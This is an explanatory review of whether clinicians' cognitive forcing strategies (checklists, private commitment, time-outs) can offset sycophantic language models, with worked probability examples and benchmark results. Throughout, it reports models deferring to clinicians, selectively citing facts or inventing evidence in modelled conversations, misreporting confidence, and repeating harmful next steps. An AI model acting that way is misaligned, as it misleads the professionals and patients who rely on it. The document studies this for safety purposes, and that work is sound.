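# Can cognitive forcing by users offset sycophantic AI in clinical and professional decisions?

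## The question and its terms

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now ask large language models for advice on their cases. These models are well known for *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. One way to address this without changing the model is *cognitive forcing*, a required step that interrupts quick judgment and makes the person reason deliberately, such as a checklist or a rule that doctors write down a diagnosis before opening the AI. The idea developed in emergency medicine, and most of the evidence on whether it can offset sycophancy comes from medicine. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite an estimate that mistaken diagnoses affect about one in 20 US adults.

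### One leg, three faults

Hartigan and colleagues describe a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes who has pain, warmth and redness in the left leg. These signs fit cellulitis, a skin infection, and a busy physician may settle on that diagnosis. A careful history might turn up recent surgery, immobility and oral contraceptive use, which together point toward deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs. Suppose the patient does have a clot and the physician consults a language model. The physician types in the history and findings, says it looks like cellulitis, and asks for a second opinion. The model agrees and suggests an antibiotic, and the patient goes home with the clot untreated.

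Bias in physicians' reasoning predates computers. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) names the two most common forms as anchoring, which is sticking to a first impression despite later evidence, and premature closure, which is reaching a conclusion before considering the necessary evidence. Ordinary care does not always correct these mistakes. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* (Hazboun, Ayasa and colleagues, 2026) discusses airway tumours that doctors treat as asthma, sometimes for months, because the treatment suits the presumed disease and nothing forces them to reconsider the diagnosis.

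*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can do harm even without sycophancy, as it would if the model had suggested gout unprompted and the physician had treated the patient for it without enough scrutiny. Researchers who study people working with AI usually measure the result as *overreliance*, which is following AI advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, *underreliance*, is rejecting advice that is right. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

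Sycophancy is a fault in the model, and it takes a comparison to see it. Give the model the same history and findings without the remark about cellulitis. If it now lists a thrombosis, the remark did the damage. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* has a name for this pattern, regressive sycophancy: the right diagnosis in answer to a neutral question, and the user's wrong diagnosis once the question contains it. If the model misses the clot both times, the error is an ordinary one. (It may not even be the model's. A physician who never asked about the surgery could not have typed it in.)

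A model can agree with a user without saying so. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, distinguish sycophancy in the usual sense from *content steering*, in which the user's own diagnoses or plans reappear in a model's answer as if they were its independent analysis. They too measure this by comparison, looking at how much of the clinician's content appears in the answer beyond what the model produces alone. In the leg case, the model might return a ranked list of possible diagnoses with cellulitis at the top and no thrombosis on it. The physician would read that list as a fresh opinion, which is much harder to discount than flattery.

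### Why a model agrees, and why it matters where

A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it to behave like a helpful assistant. This adjustment includes *preference training*, which moves the model toward answers that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. If raters like answers that agree with them, agreement earns a high score. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five assistants then in public use, across four kinds of task, and concluded that it probably reflects how developers train these models.

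Ordinary and sycophantic errors can look identical to the user, but they affect different patients. A model that misses some clots for reasons unrelated to the physician, such as a gap in its training, still catches a fair share of the clots the physician missed, which is the purpose of a second opinion. Their misses will overlap somewhat because some cases are hard for both. A sycophantic error occurs when the user is already wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right gives the right answer. A sycophantic model can therefore have respectable average accuracy, or even excellent accuracy when the clinician is excellent, while catching few of that clinician's mistakes.

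### Fast and slow reasoning

Cognitive forcing rests on a two-process account of thinking. Fast, intuitive thinking, or System 1, matches the patient to remembered cases with little conscious effort. Slow, analytic thinking, or System 2, works through findings and rules and uses up attention. Clinicians move between them, but the fast process usually leads. In a qualitative study that Hartigan and colleagues describe, emergency physicians formed most of their diagnostic hypotheses without conscious effort, either before assessing the patient or within the first five minutes.

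Researchers disagree about what this implies for error. The prevailing view in emergency medicine is that System 1, the intuitive process, produces biased answers and System 2 corrects them if something activates it. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, reject this view. They hold that both processes draw on the same knowledge, especially of cases the doctor has seen, and that errors come mainly from gaps in that knowledge. If intuition were the problem, more time should help, and they cite experiments in which it barely did. Doctors who saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and one second, and had only to call them normal or abnormal, were right about 70 to 83 per cent of the time, with a small gain at the longer exposures. When viewing times ranged from one to 20 seconds, overall accuracy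 hardly changed after five seconds.

That evidence is probably weaker for the leg than for the X-ray. Everything needed to read an image is in view, and Sokol and colleagues put error rates in visual specialties at one to two per cent, against around 15 per cent in many other areas of medicine. The physician assessing the swollen leg needs to ask another question, and looking for longer can't replace that.

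The figures that seem to favour the other side are not decisive either. Hartigan and colleagues cite a review of malpractice claims over missed or delayed emergency diagnoses, which found cognitive factors such as mistakes in judgment in 96 per cent of cases. But a mistake in judgment can come from haste or ignorance, and a claims file rarely shows which. Hindsight makes the cause even harder to judge. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study in which Zwaan and others asked physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis to spot the biases in written cases. The physicians agreed with one another no better than chance, and they found twice as many biases when the last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong.

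The dispute matters for anyone trying to offset a sycophantic model. A forced pause may help a physician remember that clots can mimic cellulitis, but it won't help one who never learned this. That physician needs a colleague, a textbook or a language model, and the less the physician knows, the more harmful it is if the model only repeats the physician's own idea.

### Croskerry's forcing strategies

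Pat Croskerry, who works on medical education at Dalhousie University in Canada, set out cognitive forcing for emergency physicians in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). It is based on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Clinicians learn where reasoning tends to go wrong and build in a step to prevent the error. Croskerry described three levels of strategy, universal, generic and specific. At the universal level, clinicians make a habit of stepping back from the working diagnosis for every patient and asking how they reached it. Generic strategies address a mistake that can occur with many diseases. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture on a hand X-ray deliberately looks for a second. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives similar generic questions, such as which diagnosis the doctor must not miss. Specific strategies address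 a known trap with a particular disease. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site at the University of Maryland, mentions a head injury mistaken for drunkenness. For the swollen leg, a specific rule might forbid writing "cellulitis" in the notes until the doctor has asked about surgery, immobility and hormones.

Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed these strategies in a wider class of "forcing functions", which vary in strength. At the strongest extreme, a hospital removes concentrated potassium from its wards so that nobody can inject it by mistake, however tired they are. Cognitive forcing is much weaker because it works only if the clinician remembers the rule and consciously applies it. Replacing a sycophantic model with one that does not defer to its users is closer to removing the potassium, and much of the argument over remedies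 is about whether to use stronger or weaker forcing functions.

Several kinds of forced step recur in the research. A *checklist* is a fixed set of prompts that the clinician goes through on each case. The trial report *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* describes one called SLOW, which prompts clinicians to ask whether they are *sure*, *look* again for what is *lacking* and what *links* the findings, and consider both whether the *opposite* could be true and what the *worst* case is. A *diagnostic time-out* is a planned pause to re-examine a working diagnosis. In First10EM's *Cognitive errors in medicine*, an emergency physician describes trying to stop twice with every patient, just before entering the first orders and just before discharge. *Forced alternatives* require the clinician to name other explanations before settling on one, for instance by writing out a full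 list of candidate diagnoses and returning to it when the test results arrive.

Two more steps concern what the clinician does with a first opinion. *Private commitment* means recording one's own judgment before consulting the AI, without showing it to the AI. An earlier version is what Croskerry and colleagues call exposure control. They reported in 2013 that some emergency physicians avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, but Croskerry's group knew of no published example. *Disclosed commitment* means stating one's judgment to the AI before it answers, as the physician did with the leg. Lopez and colleagues used this in an experiment. They gave models a *vignette*, a written case used in place of a real patient, and a clinician's list of diagnoses from which they had removed the correct one. They told the models to do their own analysis and not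 to mimic the clinician.

These two steps can feel identical to the clinician, who thinks first in both. They differ only in whether the clinician puts the resulting judgment into the prompt. The usual labels for the order of work don't make this distinction. In *AI-first* work, the AI gives its assessment before the clinician does. In *clinician-first* work, the AI's assessment comes second, but the clinician's may be private or disclosed to the AI. German trainees in general practice interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said they typically form their own ideas and then use a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." How useful that check is depends a good deal on whether the trainee included those ideas in the prompt.

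### An adviser that follows

Croskerry designed cognitive forcing to counter a person's own bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it as a way to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions from an AI. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. In one version participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it, in another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third they chose first and could then revise. The third version is private commitment, since the simulated AI did not take the first choice into account. The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, because a remedy that requires such thinking may mostly help people who enjoy it.

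Neither use assumed an adviser that follows the user, and such an adviser weakens both. Buçinca and colleagues expected the choose-first design to work especially well when the AI disagreed with participants, because they would then wonder why. A sycophantic model that has seen the user's choice agrees with it, which removes that prompt to think. Croskerry's time-out has a similar weakness when the physician consults such a model. The physician may pause before discharging the patient with the swollen leg and honestly review the evidence for cellulitis, but the model then agrees with the physician in what seems to be a separate opinion.

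Forcing might still help by changing what the user tells the model, an effect its inventors had no reason to consider. A physician who has had to name an alternative may type "cellulitis or a clot?" instead of "cellulitis", and one who commits to a diagnosis privately gives the model no opinion to agree with. A forced step can therefore change how carefully the person checks the answer or what they ask in the first place, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

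People who have considered the problem lean toward one of three answers. The most hopeful is that users' own effort is enough. The trainee who will not be persuaded takes roughly this position for personal use. Lopez and colleagues supply some methods for it. Users can ask the more compliant models for their view before giving their own, and tell the model when they are unsure.

Others hold that the model has to change. Lopez and colleagues themselves expect more from different training than from any workflow, and trace the model's tendency to agree to training methods that developers tuned for consumers. Sokol and colleagues, who write about predictive systems in general, object to tools that give doctors a ready-made conclusion and would redesign them to support doctors' reasoning. A forced step also adds work with every patient, and Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades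 of diagnostic safety research*, want strong evidence before anyone adds to clinicians' workload.

The remaining answer is that both are needed. The physician Arthur Lazarus argues for this in *How artificial intelligence sycophancy distorts clinical decision-making* (2026), mostly with patients in mind. He says users should put their beliefs to a chatbot as questions, and developers should judge models by whether they promote accurate reasoning instead of by satisfaction and continued use. Lopez and colleagues also support this answer, since they want hospitals to design prompts, staff training, safeguards and workflows together. Defending it requires showing that each half adds something the other cannot. If a retrained model no longer deferred to its users, forced steps could correct only the older problems of the clinician's own bias and automation bias.

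## What an agreeable second opinion is worth

Simple probability shows how much accuracy a user loses when a model is deferential, and how much of it the user can recover by thinking harder. Suppose the patient with the swollen leg has either cellulitis or a clot. The physician is right about 70 per cent of such patients, and the model is right about 80 per cent when it hasn't heard the physician's opinion. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the model does no worse on the patients the physician gets wrong. The *deference rate*, s, is the share of cases in which the model repeats the physician's view instead of giving its own. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) also describes sycophancy as a fixed probability that the model gives the user's stated view, whatever its own evidence.

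### A thousand swollen legs

Out of 1,000 patients, the physician diagnoses 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly. A model that never defers agrees with the physician on 560 of the correct diagnoses. It also agrees on 60 of the incorrect ones, because there are only two possible diagnoses, so the physician and the model give the same answer when both are wrong. The physician is therefore right in 560 of the 620 cases where the model agrees, or about 90 per cent. The model disagrees in the other 380 cases, and the physician is wrong in 240 of those.

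If the model defers half the time, it agrees with the physician on 630 of the 700 cases they got right and 180 of the 300 they got wrong, so its agreement warrants only 78 per cent confidence. If it always defers, the physician's confidence should stay at 70 per cent when it agrees.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. The odds that the physician is right start at 7 to 3. Agreement multiplies them by the ratio of two probabilities, that of agreement when the physician is right and that of agreement when the physician is wrong:

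(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s))

This ratio is 4 when s = 0, 1.5 when s = 0.5, and 1 when s = 1. For disagreement the ratio is 0.2(1 − s) / 0.8(1 − s), which equals one quarter for any s below 1 because the (1 − s) cancels. A more sycophantic model disagrees less often, but its disagreement is equally strong evidence, and the physician's diagnosis then has about a 37 per cent chance of being right.

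| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model disagrees | 38% | 19% | never |
| Confidence warranted in the physician's diagnosis after agreement | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| Confidence warranted in it after disagreement | 37% | 37% | – |
| Share of the physician's errors that the model flags | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy if the physician switches at every disagreement | 80% | 75% | 70% |

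In the last row, the loss from deference looks fairly small, at five percentage points for s = 0.5. That is a net figure, because the half-deferential model flags 120 fewer errors per 1,000 patients but also raises 70 fewer false alarms. If a physician responds to disagreement by ordering an ultrasound instead of switching, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary scan. For that physician, the 120 missing warnings matter much more than the 70 avoided scans.

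The row also depends on the model being the better diagnostician. If the physician were right 90 per cent of the time, their diagnosis would still have a 69 per cent chance of being correct after a disagreement. Switching would then be a mistake, and a deferential model would protect a physician who switched too readily.

Agreement can lose far more of its value when the disease is rare. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag one per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do so independently, it is 83 per cent. But if the AI repeats the doctor's flag half the time, the chance of disease when both flag a patient falls to about 11 per cent.

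### Calibration and information

A physician who mistakes a half-deferential model for an independent one will feel 90 per cent sure after each agreement but be right only 78 per cent of the time. Once the physician learns the true value of s and lowers their confidence to 78 per cent, it matches accuracy again, which is what *calibration* means. But 180 of the 810 agreements are still on wrong diagnoses, and the physician can't tell which. The model would have flagged 120 of those if it had answered independently, and lowering confidence doesn't recover those warnings.

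Discounting the model's agreement can still prompt the physician to look elsewhere, since a scan that seemed unnecessary at 90 per cent confidence may seem worthwhile at 78 per cent. But this requires many more scans for each error found. With a model that never defers, scanning the 380 patients in dispute finds 240 errors, or 63 per hundred scans. With the half-deferential model, scanning the disputed patients finds only 120 errors, and finding the other 180 means scanning everyone else, which finds 22 per hundred scans. A user's effort can replace the lost information, but only by prompting extra scans to supply it.

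Two formal papers make the same division. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies AI agents that misreport their confidence to users deciding whether to delegate a task. It splits the user's loss into a part that a sophisticated user can recover by anticipating the agent's strategy, and a part due to "information destruction", which every user loses. Amin and colleagues prove that, for common measures of error, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. Perfect discounting can only reduce that penalty to zero.

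A serious objection to all this is that sycophancy may slant an answer without replacing it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, model an adviser that receives a signal about the truth and shifts its message toward the user's leaning. A user who knows the exact shift can subtract it and recover the full signal, while one who knows only the average shift still gets a usable signal with some added noise. In this model, knowing about sycophancy restores information as well as calibration. Their experiment with 1,500 people fits the model reasonably well, since advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot still brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

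Which account applies probably depends on the form of the answer. If the model moves thrombosis from first to third on its list, a physician who knows it tends to do this can move it back up. If the model drops thrombosis from the list, or answers only "cellulitis", the physician has nothing to correct. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had conversations of several messages, with arguments on both sides, which preserve more of the information than a one-word diagnosis would.

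### Keeping the opinion out of the prompt

The deference rate applies only when the model is given a view to defer to. If users commit to an answer privately and then ask a neutral question, a model with s = 0.5 behaves as if s were 0, and the share of errors flagged rises from 40 back to 80 per cent without any change to the model. If they disclose their answer, the share stays at 40 per cent. Trials are needed to measure the size of the effect in practice, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites one in which a model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first.

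The question has to be neutral, which is harder than it sounds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research on web searches in which people type "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't notice the bias. A physician who privately favours cellulitis may describe the redness in detail and leave out the long flight. The model can then infer the physician's opinion even though it was not stated, and it has less information to reason from.

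Withholding the physician's opinion may also have a drawback. The physician has seen the leg, so their opinion is evidence, and sometimes good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as moving further toward the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies, which implies that some movement is correct. In the worked example, a model that gave the physician's opinion the weight it deserved would never change its diagnosis. If told "cellulitis", its confidence in a clot would fall from 80 to 63 per cent, and it would still diagnose a clot.

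Deference can even help if the model defers only on cases where the physician is the better judge. Suppose its 80 per cent accuracy is an average: it is always right about half the patients and right 60 per cent of the time about the rest. If it defers only on the harder half, s is still 0.5, but a physician who switches at every disagreement is now right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the model never defers. However, a model that gave its own answer with a confidence level would serve the physician at least as well. The physician could overrule it when its confidence was low, and would know which agreements were little better than guesses.

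### When the user does not know the rate

Nobody gives the physician a value for s, but the calculation for a single consultation requires only the average of the values the physician considers possible. A physician who thinks every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely should be 78 per cent confident after the AI agrees, the same as one who knows that s is 0.5.

Learning the rate from experience is harder. In the example, a half-deferential model disagrees with the physician on 19 patients in 100. But a physician and a model that were each right 90 per cent of the time, with no deference, would disagree on about 18 in 100. From the disagreements alone, a physician can hardly distinguish being mediocre with a deferential model from being excellent with an excellent model, and will probably prefer the second explanation. People also usually find a colleague's agreement more convincing if the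 colleague sometimes objects, as this model does. Outcomes would settle the matter, but the physician may never learn them, because a patient sent home with a missed clot may go to another hospital.

Physicians' errors in estimating s are unlikely to cancel out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy increases users' trust in a model and their reliance on it. If that holds for physicians, they will underestimate s most where it is highest.

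Asking the model again might help, depending on what makes it defer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* assumes that whether the model defers in one response is independent of whether it defers in the others. If so, and if the model's own view stays the same, asking the question in three separate conversations would raise the share of errors flagged at least once from 40 to 70 per cent. If a particular wording produces deference every time, all three answers will repeat the same opinion, and the physician may well treat them as independent.

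### Errors in common

The example assumed that physician and model err independently, which overstates the model's value. Some cases are hard for both, and a model that learned from medical writing may have picked up the habits that mislead doctors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 60 patients in 1,000. Suppose they are both wrong on 120, with each one's overall accuracy unchanged. A model that never defers then flags 60 per cent of the physician's errors instead of 80, and when the two agree, the physician can be 84 per cent confident instead of 90. A model with s = 0.5 flags only 30 per cent of the errors.

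Neither private commitment nor a less sycophantic AI fixes this part of the loss, which can make advice harmful. In a model by Amin and colleagues, a person and an AI draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. A perfectly rational person always gains something from the advice, though less as the overlap grows. A person who treats the two opinions as independent counts the shared clues twice. At moderate overlap, a weak AI then makes that person's decisions worse than they would be without AI. At high overlap, using the AI's advice is never that person's best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

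Hospitals could in principle measure how often clinicians and a model are wrong about the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit in which clinicians record their diagnoses unaided, the model receives the same information, and reviewers count the cases both got wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5 per cent and the model in 7.5 per cent. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, about twice as many. They also propose repeating the audit with clinicians using the model.

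Deference would show in that second round. At s = 0.5 in the leg example, the physician is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and the model's answers are wrong in 25 per cent. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 7.5 per cent of cases, but both are wrong in 18 per cent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the gap between two such figures excess joint error, and in this example deference accounts for all of it. Comparing the two rounds would separate mistakes that physician and model would both make on their own from the physician's mistakes that the model repeats. The practical difficulty is that the test needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at their example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass their test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

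### Ideal reasoners in long conversations

So far the physician has asked once and received a diagnosis. Real conversations continue, and they include facts and arguments as well as conclusions. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens in such conversations when the user is perfectly rational, so lazy thinking can't explain a bad outcome.

Batista and Griffiths consider a user who has seen some evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with more examples drawn from the world, but a sycophantic one replies with examples of what the world would look like if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as usual. They prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis stays the same as it was after the first evidence, so the conversations bring users no closer to the truth on average. Meanwhile,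 each user grows steadily surer of the hypothesis they mentioned.

The proof assumes that the user doesn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. The examples reflect only what the user said, so a user who knew this would give them no weight. That user would avoid the false confidence but still learn nothing, as in the s = 1 column of the table.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a chatbot that is sycophantic some of the time. The user starts out considering a true claim and a false one equally likely, and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds, favouring whichever claim currently seems more likely. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing toward the truth. In an impartial round, it reports one at random. In a sycophantic round, it reports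 whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if that means inventing evidence. (They cite an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of current models' responses are sycophantic.) They call a spiral "catastrophic" if the user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false claim.

Among users who assume the chatbot is impartial, such spirals are very rare if it actually is. They become significantly more common once one round in ten is sycophantic, and occur in half of all conversations when every round is. Barring the chatbot from making things up helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which true facts to mention. In the case of the leg, it could dwell on the warmth, the redness and the diabetes and never mention the surgery, and a physician who checked every statement would find no mistake.

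The researchers then gave the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot works, except for its rate of sycophancy, which the user had to infer. Spirals became much rarer at every rate, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 per cent of rounds were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent they declined, since constant agreement is easy to notice. A chatbot limited to true facts harmed this informed user more than one that could invent them, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

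The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the title makes the informed user's position sound worse than it is. A person who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates they thought possible. The dramatic figures are for users who misunderstand the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases can be small but reply, fairly, that small rates matter among a billion users. The result about true facts is more relevant to a physician with one question about a leg, because a short answer can also be selective.

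### A rate that responds to the user

All these calculations use a fixed deference rate, but the actual rate may change. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, and this feedback speeds up the spiral.

Users' caution could also increase sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) imagine a company whose AI may be less reliable in the user's field than advertised. The company chooses how the AI reports in order to hide this, and gains no reward for agreement itself. If users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, because a well-informed adviser's answers would differ more from what the user expects. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy becomes sycophantic for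 at least some answers, because answers close to the user's own view are checked less.

Amoei and colleagues would have clinicians record a judgment in every case and send disagreements with the AI to a second clinician. This is sensible if the model is fixed, since in the leg example the physician is wrong in 63 per cent of disagreements and at most 30 per cent of agreements. But in Cheng and Reshidi's theory, checking only disagreements gives a company reason to train its model to agree with users. The theory assumes that the company anticipates how users check, and one hospital's policy would have little effect on its training. If most users worked this way, checking some of the agreements as well would reduce the advantage of flattery.

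## How far clinical language models follow the user

The calculations so far used an assumed deference rate. Researchers measure how far real models follow their users by taking a case with a known answer, adding someone's opinion to the prompt, and checking whether the model's answer changes. No clinician has to make a decision, so researchers can run thousands of trials. Models follow their users in these tests, but the rate differs widely between models, and it varies so much with how the opinion is stated that no single rate describes even one model.

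### Sixty-one hard cases

The most thorough of these tests is by Lopez and colleagues. They took 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the doctors start to reason about it. They then ran eight models in 21 variants, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each variant answered each case 20 times in three conditions. In the first, it saw only the case. In the second, it also saw expert reasoning from the published discussion, with sensible next steps and a list of diagnoses that included the right one. In the third, it saw the case with misleading reasoning, which gave next steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest and a list of diagnoses that left out the right one.

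Models working alone named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8 per cent of runs. After they saw the expert's list, the share rose to 93.5 per cent, although the prompt told them not to mimic the clinician. For next steps, it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. Only the increases count as content steering, because the models sometimes matched the expert without seeing the list. When GPT-4o saw lists that clinicians had written during an earlier trial, the increase for diagnoses was much larger, from 8.3 to 79.4 per cent.

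When given expert reasoning, the models also listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. But the expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model that merely copied it would have improved too, and Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The improvement also helps the clinician less than the model, because the clinician had already listed the right diagnosis before asking.

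Misleading reasoning lowered the figure by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 fell from 75.5 to 65.1 per cent with reasoning switched off, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning. In the simple model of the swollen leg, GPT-5's drop with reasoning off corresponds to a deference rate of about 0.14.

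That is probably an underestimate of what a wrong opinion can do. The misleading list only left out the right diagnosis, and the model was free to add it to a list of up to seven. Nobody argued against it. Some models may also have seen these published cases in training, which would help them hold on to the right answer whatever the clinician wrote. (The researchers compared cases from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older ones.)

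### Winning an argument with the model

Lopez and colleagues then tested how the model responded when a clinician disagreed with it. They used conversations in which the model's own list of diagnoses included the right one, and asked it to pick one. When it picked wrongly, a scripted clinician argued for the right diagnosis, and the model's *corrigibility* is the share of these runs in which it accepted the correction. When it picked correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, and its *resilience* is the share of these runs in which it kept its answer. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a model could get perfect corrigibility by always giving in, or perfect resilience by never doing so.

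| | Wrong model accepts a correct challenge | Right model resists a false one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5, reasoning variants | 26–28% | 93–94% |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking variant | 12% | 93% |

GPT-4o changed its answer under nearly every challenge, while the GPT-5 reasoning variants mostly kept theirs under both kinds. That resistance is less useful than independent judgment would be, because the reasoning variants usually keep their answers even when they are wrong. Suppose a physician and a model disagree and one of them is right. If GPT-5 with reasoning off switches to the physician's answer, the odds that the physician is right rise by a factor of 1.9, and if it keeps its own answer, they fall to a quarter of what they were. If a reasoning variant switches, the odds rise by a factor of about four, which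 is stronger evidence, but it rarely switches. If it keeps its answer, the odds fall by only about a fifth. GPT-4o switches so often that its agreement is almost no evidence that the physician is right.

In 20 of the 21 variants, models gave in more often to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to a poor one. Even so, GPT-4o accepted 78.5 per cent of diagnoses that no experienced clinician would have listed. Giving reasons for the wrong diagnosis had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 with reasoning off abandoned a correct answer in 16.5 per cent of runs when the clinician just asserted the wrong one, and in 45.7 per cent when the clinician gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.9 per cent of runs without reasons and 42.9 per cent with them. Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasons may give some models something to criticise, while those models treat a bare assertion as authoritative,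 but the researchers didn't test this.

### Harmful next steps

The misleading reasoning also included three to six bad next steps per case, such as delaying a necessary treatment. After clinicians rated how much harm each step could do on a World Health Organization scale, 246 harmful steps remained. The table shows the percentage of these steps that models repeated in at least one of 20 runs, except in the last row, which shows the percentage they repeated in more than half of the runs.

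| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 88 | 90 | 78 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59 | 49 | 38 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39 | 34 | 31 | 11 |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Average, in more than half of runs | 22 | 23 | 10 | 5 |

Most variants repeated dangerous steps less often than mild ones, which suggests some judgment about content. The last row is closer to the risk in a single consultation, since a clinician normally asks once. (Lopez and colleagues also tested prompts and filters that reduce the echoing.)

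Models also proposed some of these harmful steps when working alone, without seeing the clinician's reasoning. Exposure to that reasoning raised the share of harmful steps in GPT-4o's answers by 34.2 percentage points, but in Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most. Gemini's harmful suggestions were therefore mostly ordinary errors, which a clinician could not have prevented by withholding their reasoning.

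### A wrong opinion from a colleague

A model might follow clinicians because it follows everyone, or because it treats them as authorities. To distinguish these explanations, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the findings of 1,035 cases over several messages in *ROUNDS* and asked for a diagnosis. They then suggested the same wrong diagnosis, attributing it to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate when the suggestion came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the source. It was right in 64.9 per cent of cases after the clinicians' advice and 71.8 per cent after the neighbours'.

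Medical training did not stop the models from following clinicians' wrong advice. MedGemma-27B, which Google adapted for medicine, changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 30.9 per cent of all cases after the clinicians' advice and in 1.2 per cent after the neighbours'. In 97 per cent of the changes after clinicians' advice, its new answer was the disease they had named. On two of the five sets of cases, all four medical models showed larger gaps between the effects of clinicians' and neighbours' advice than the three general models did. The medical and general models also differed in other ways, so the medical training may not be the cause.

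*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested both right and wrong advice on 308 exam-style questions. Including right advice matters because it is reasonable to trust a clinician more than a layperson, and a test that offers only wrong advice counts every change of answer as a mistake. When Claude Sonnet 5 and the adviser differed, the model switched to a medical student's answer 3.5 per cent of the time and to a specialist's 14.4 per cent of the time. Right answers from a specialist raised its accuracy by 8.8 points, but right answers from a student lowered it by 4.2 points, which is hard to defend as sensible weighing of evidence.

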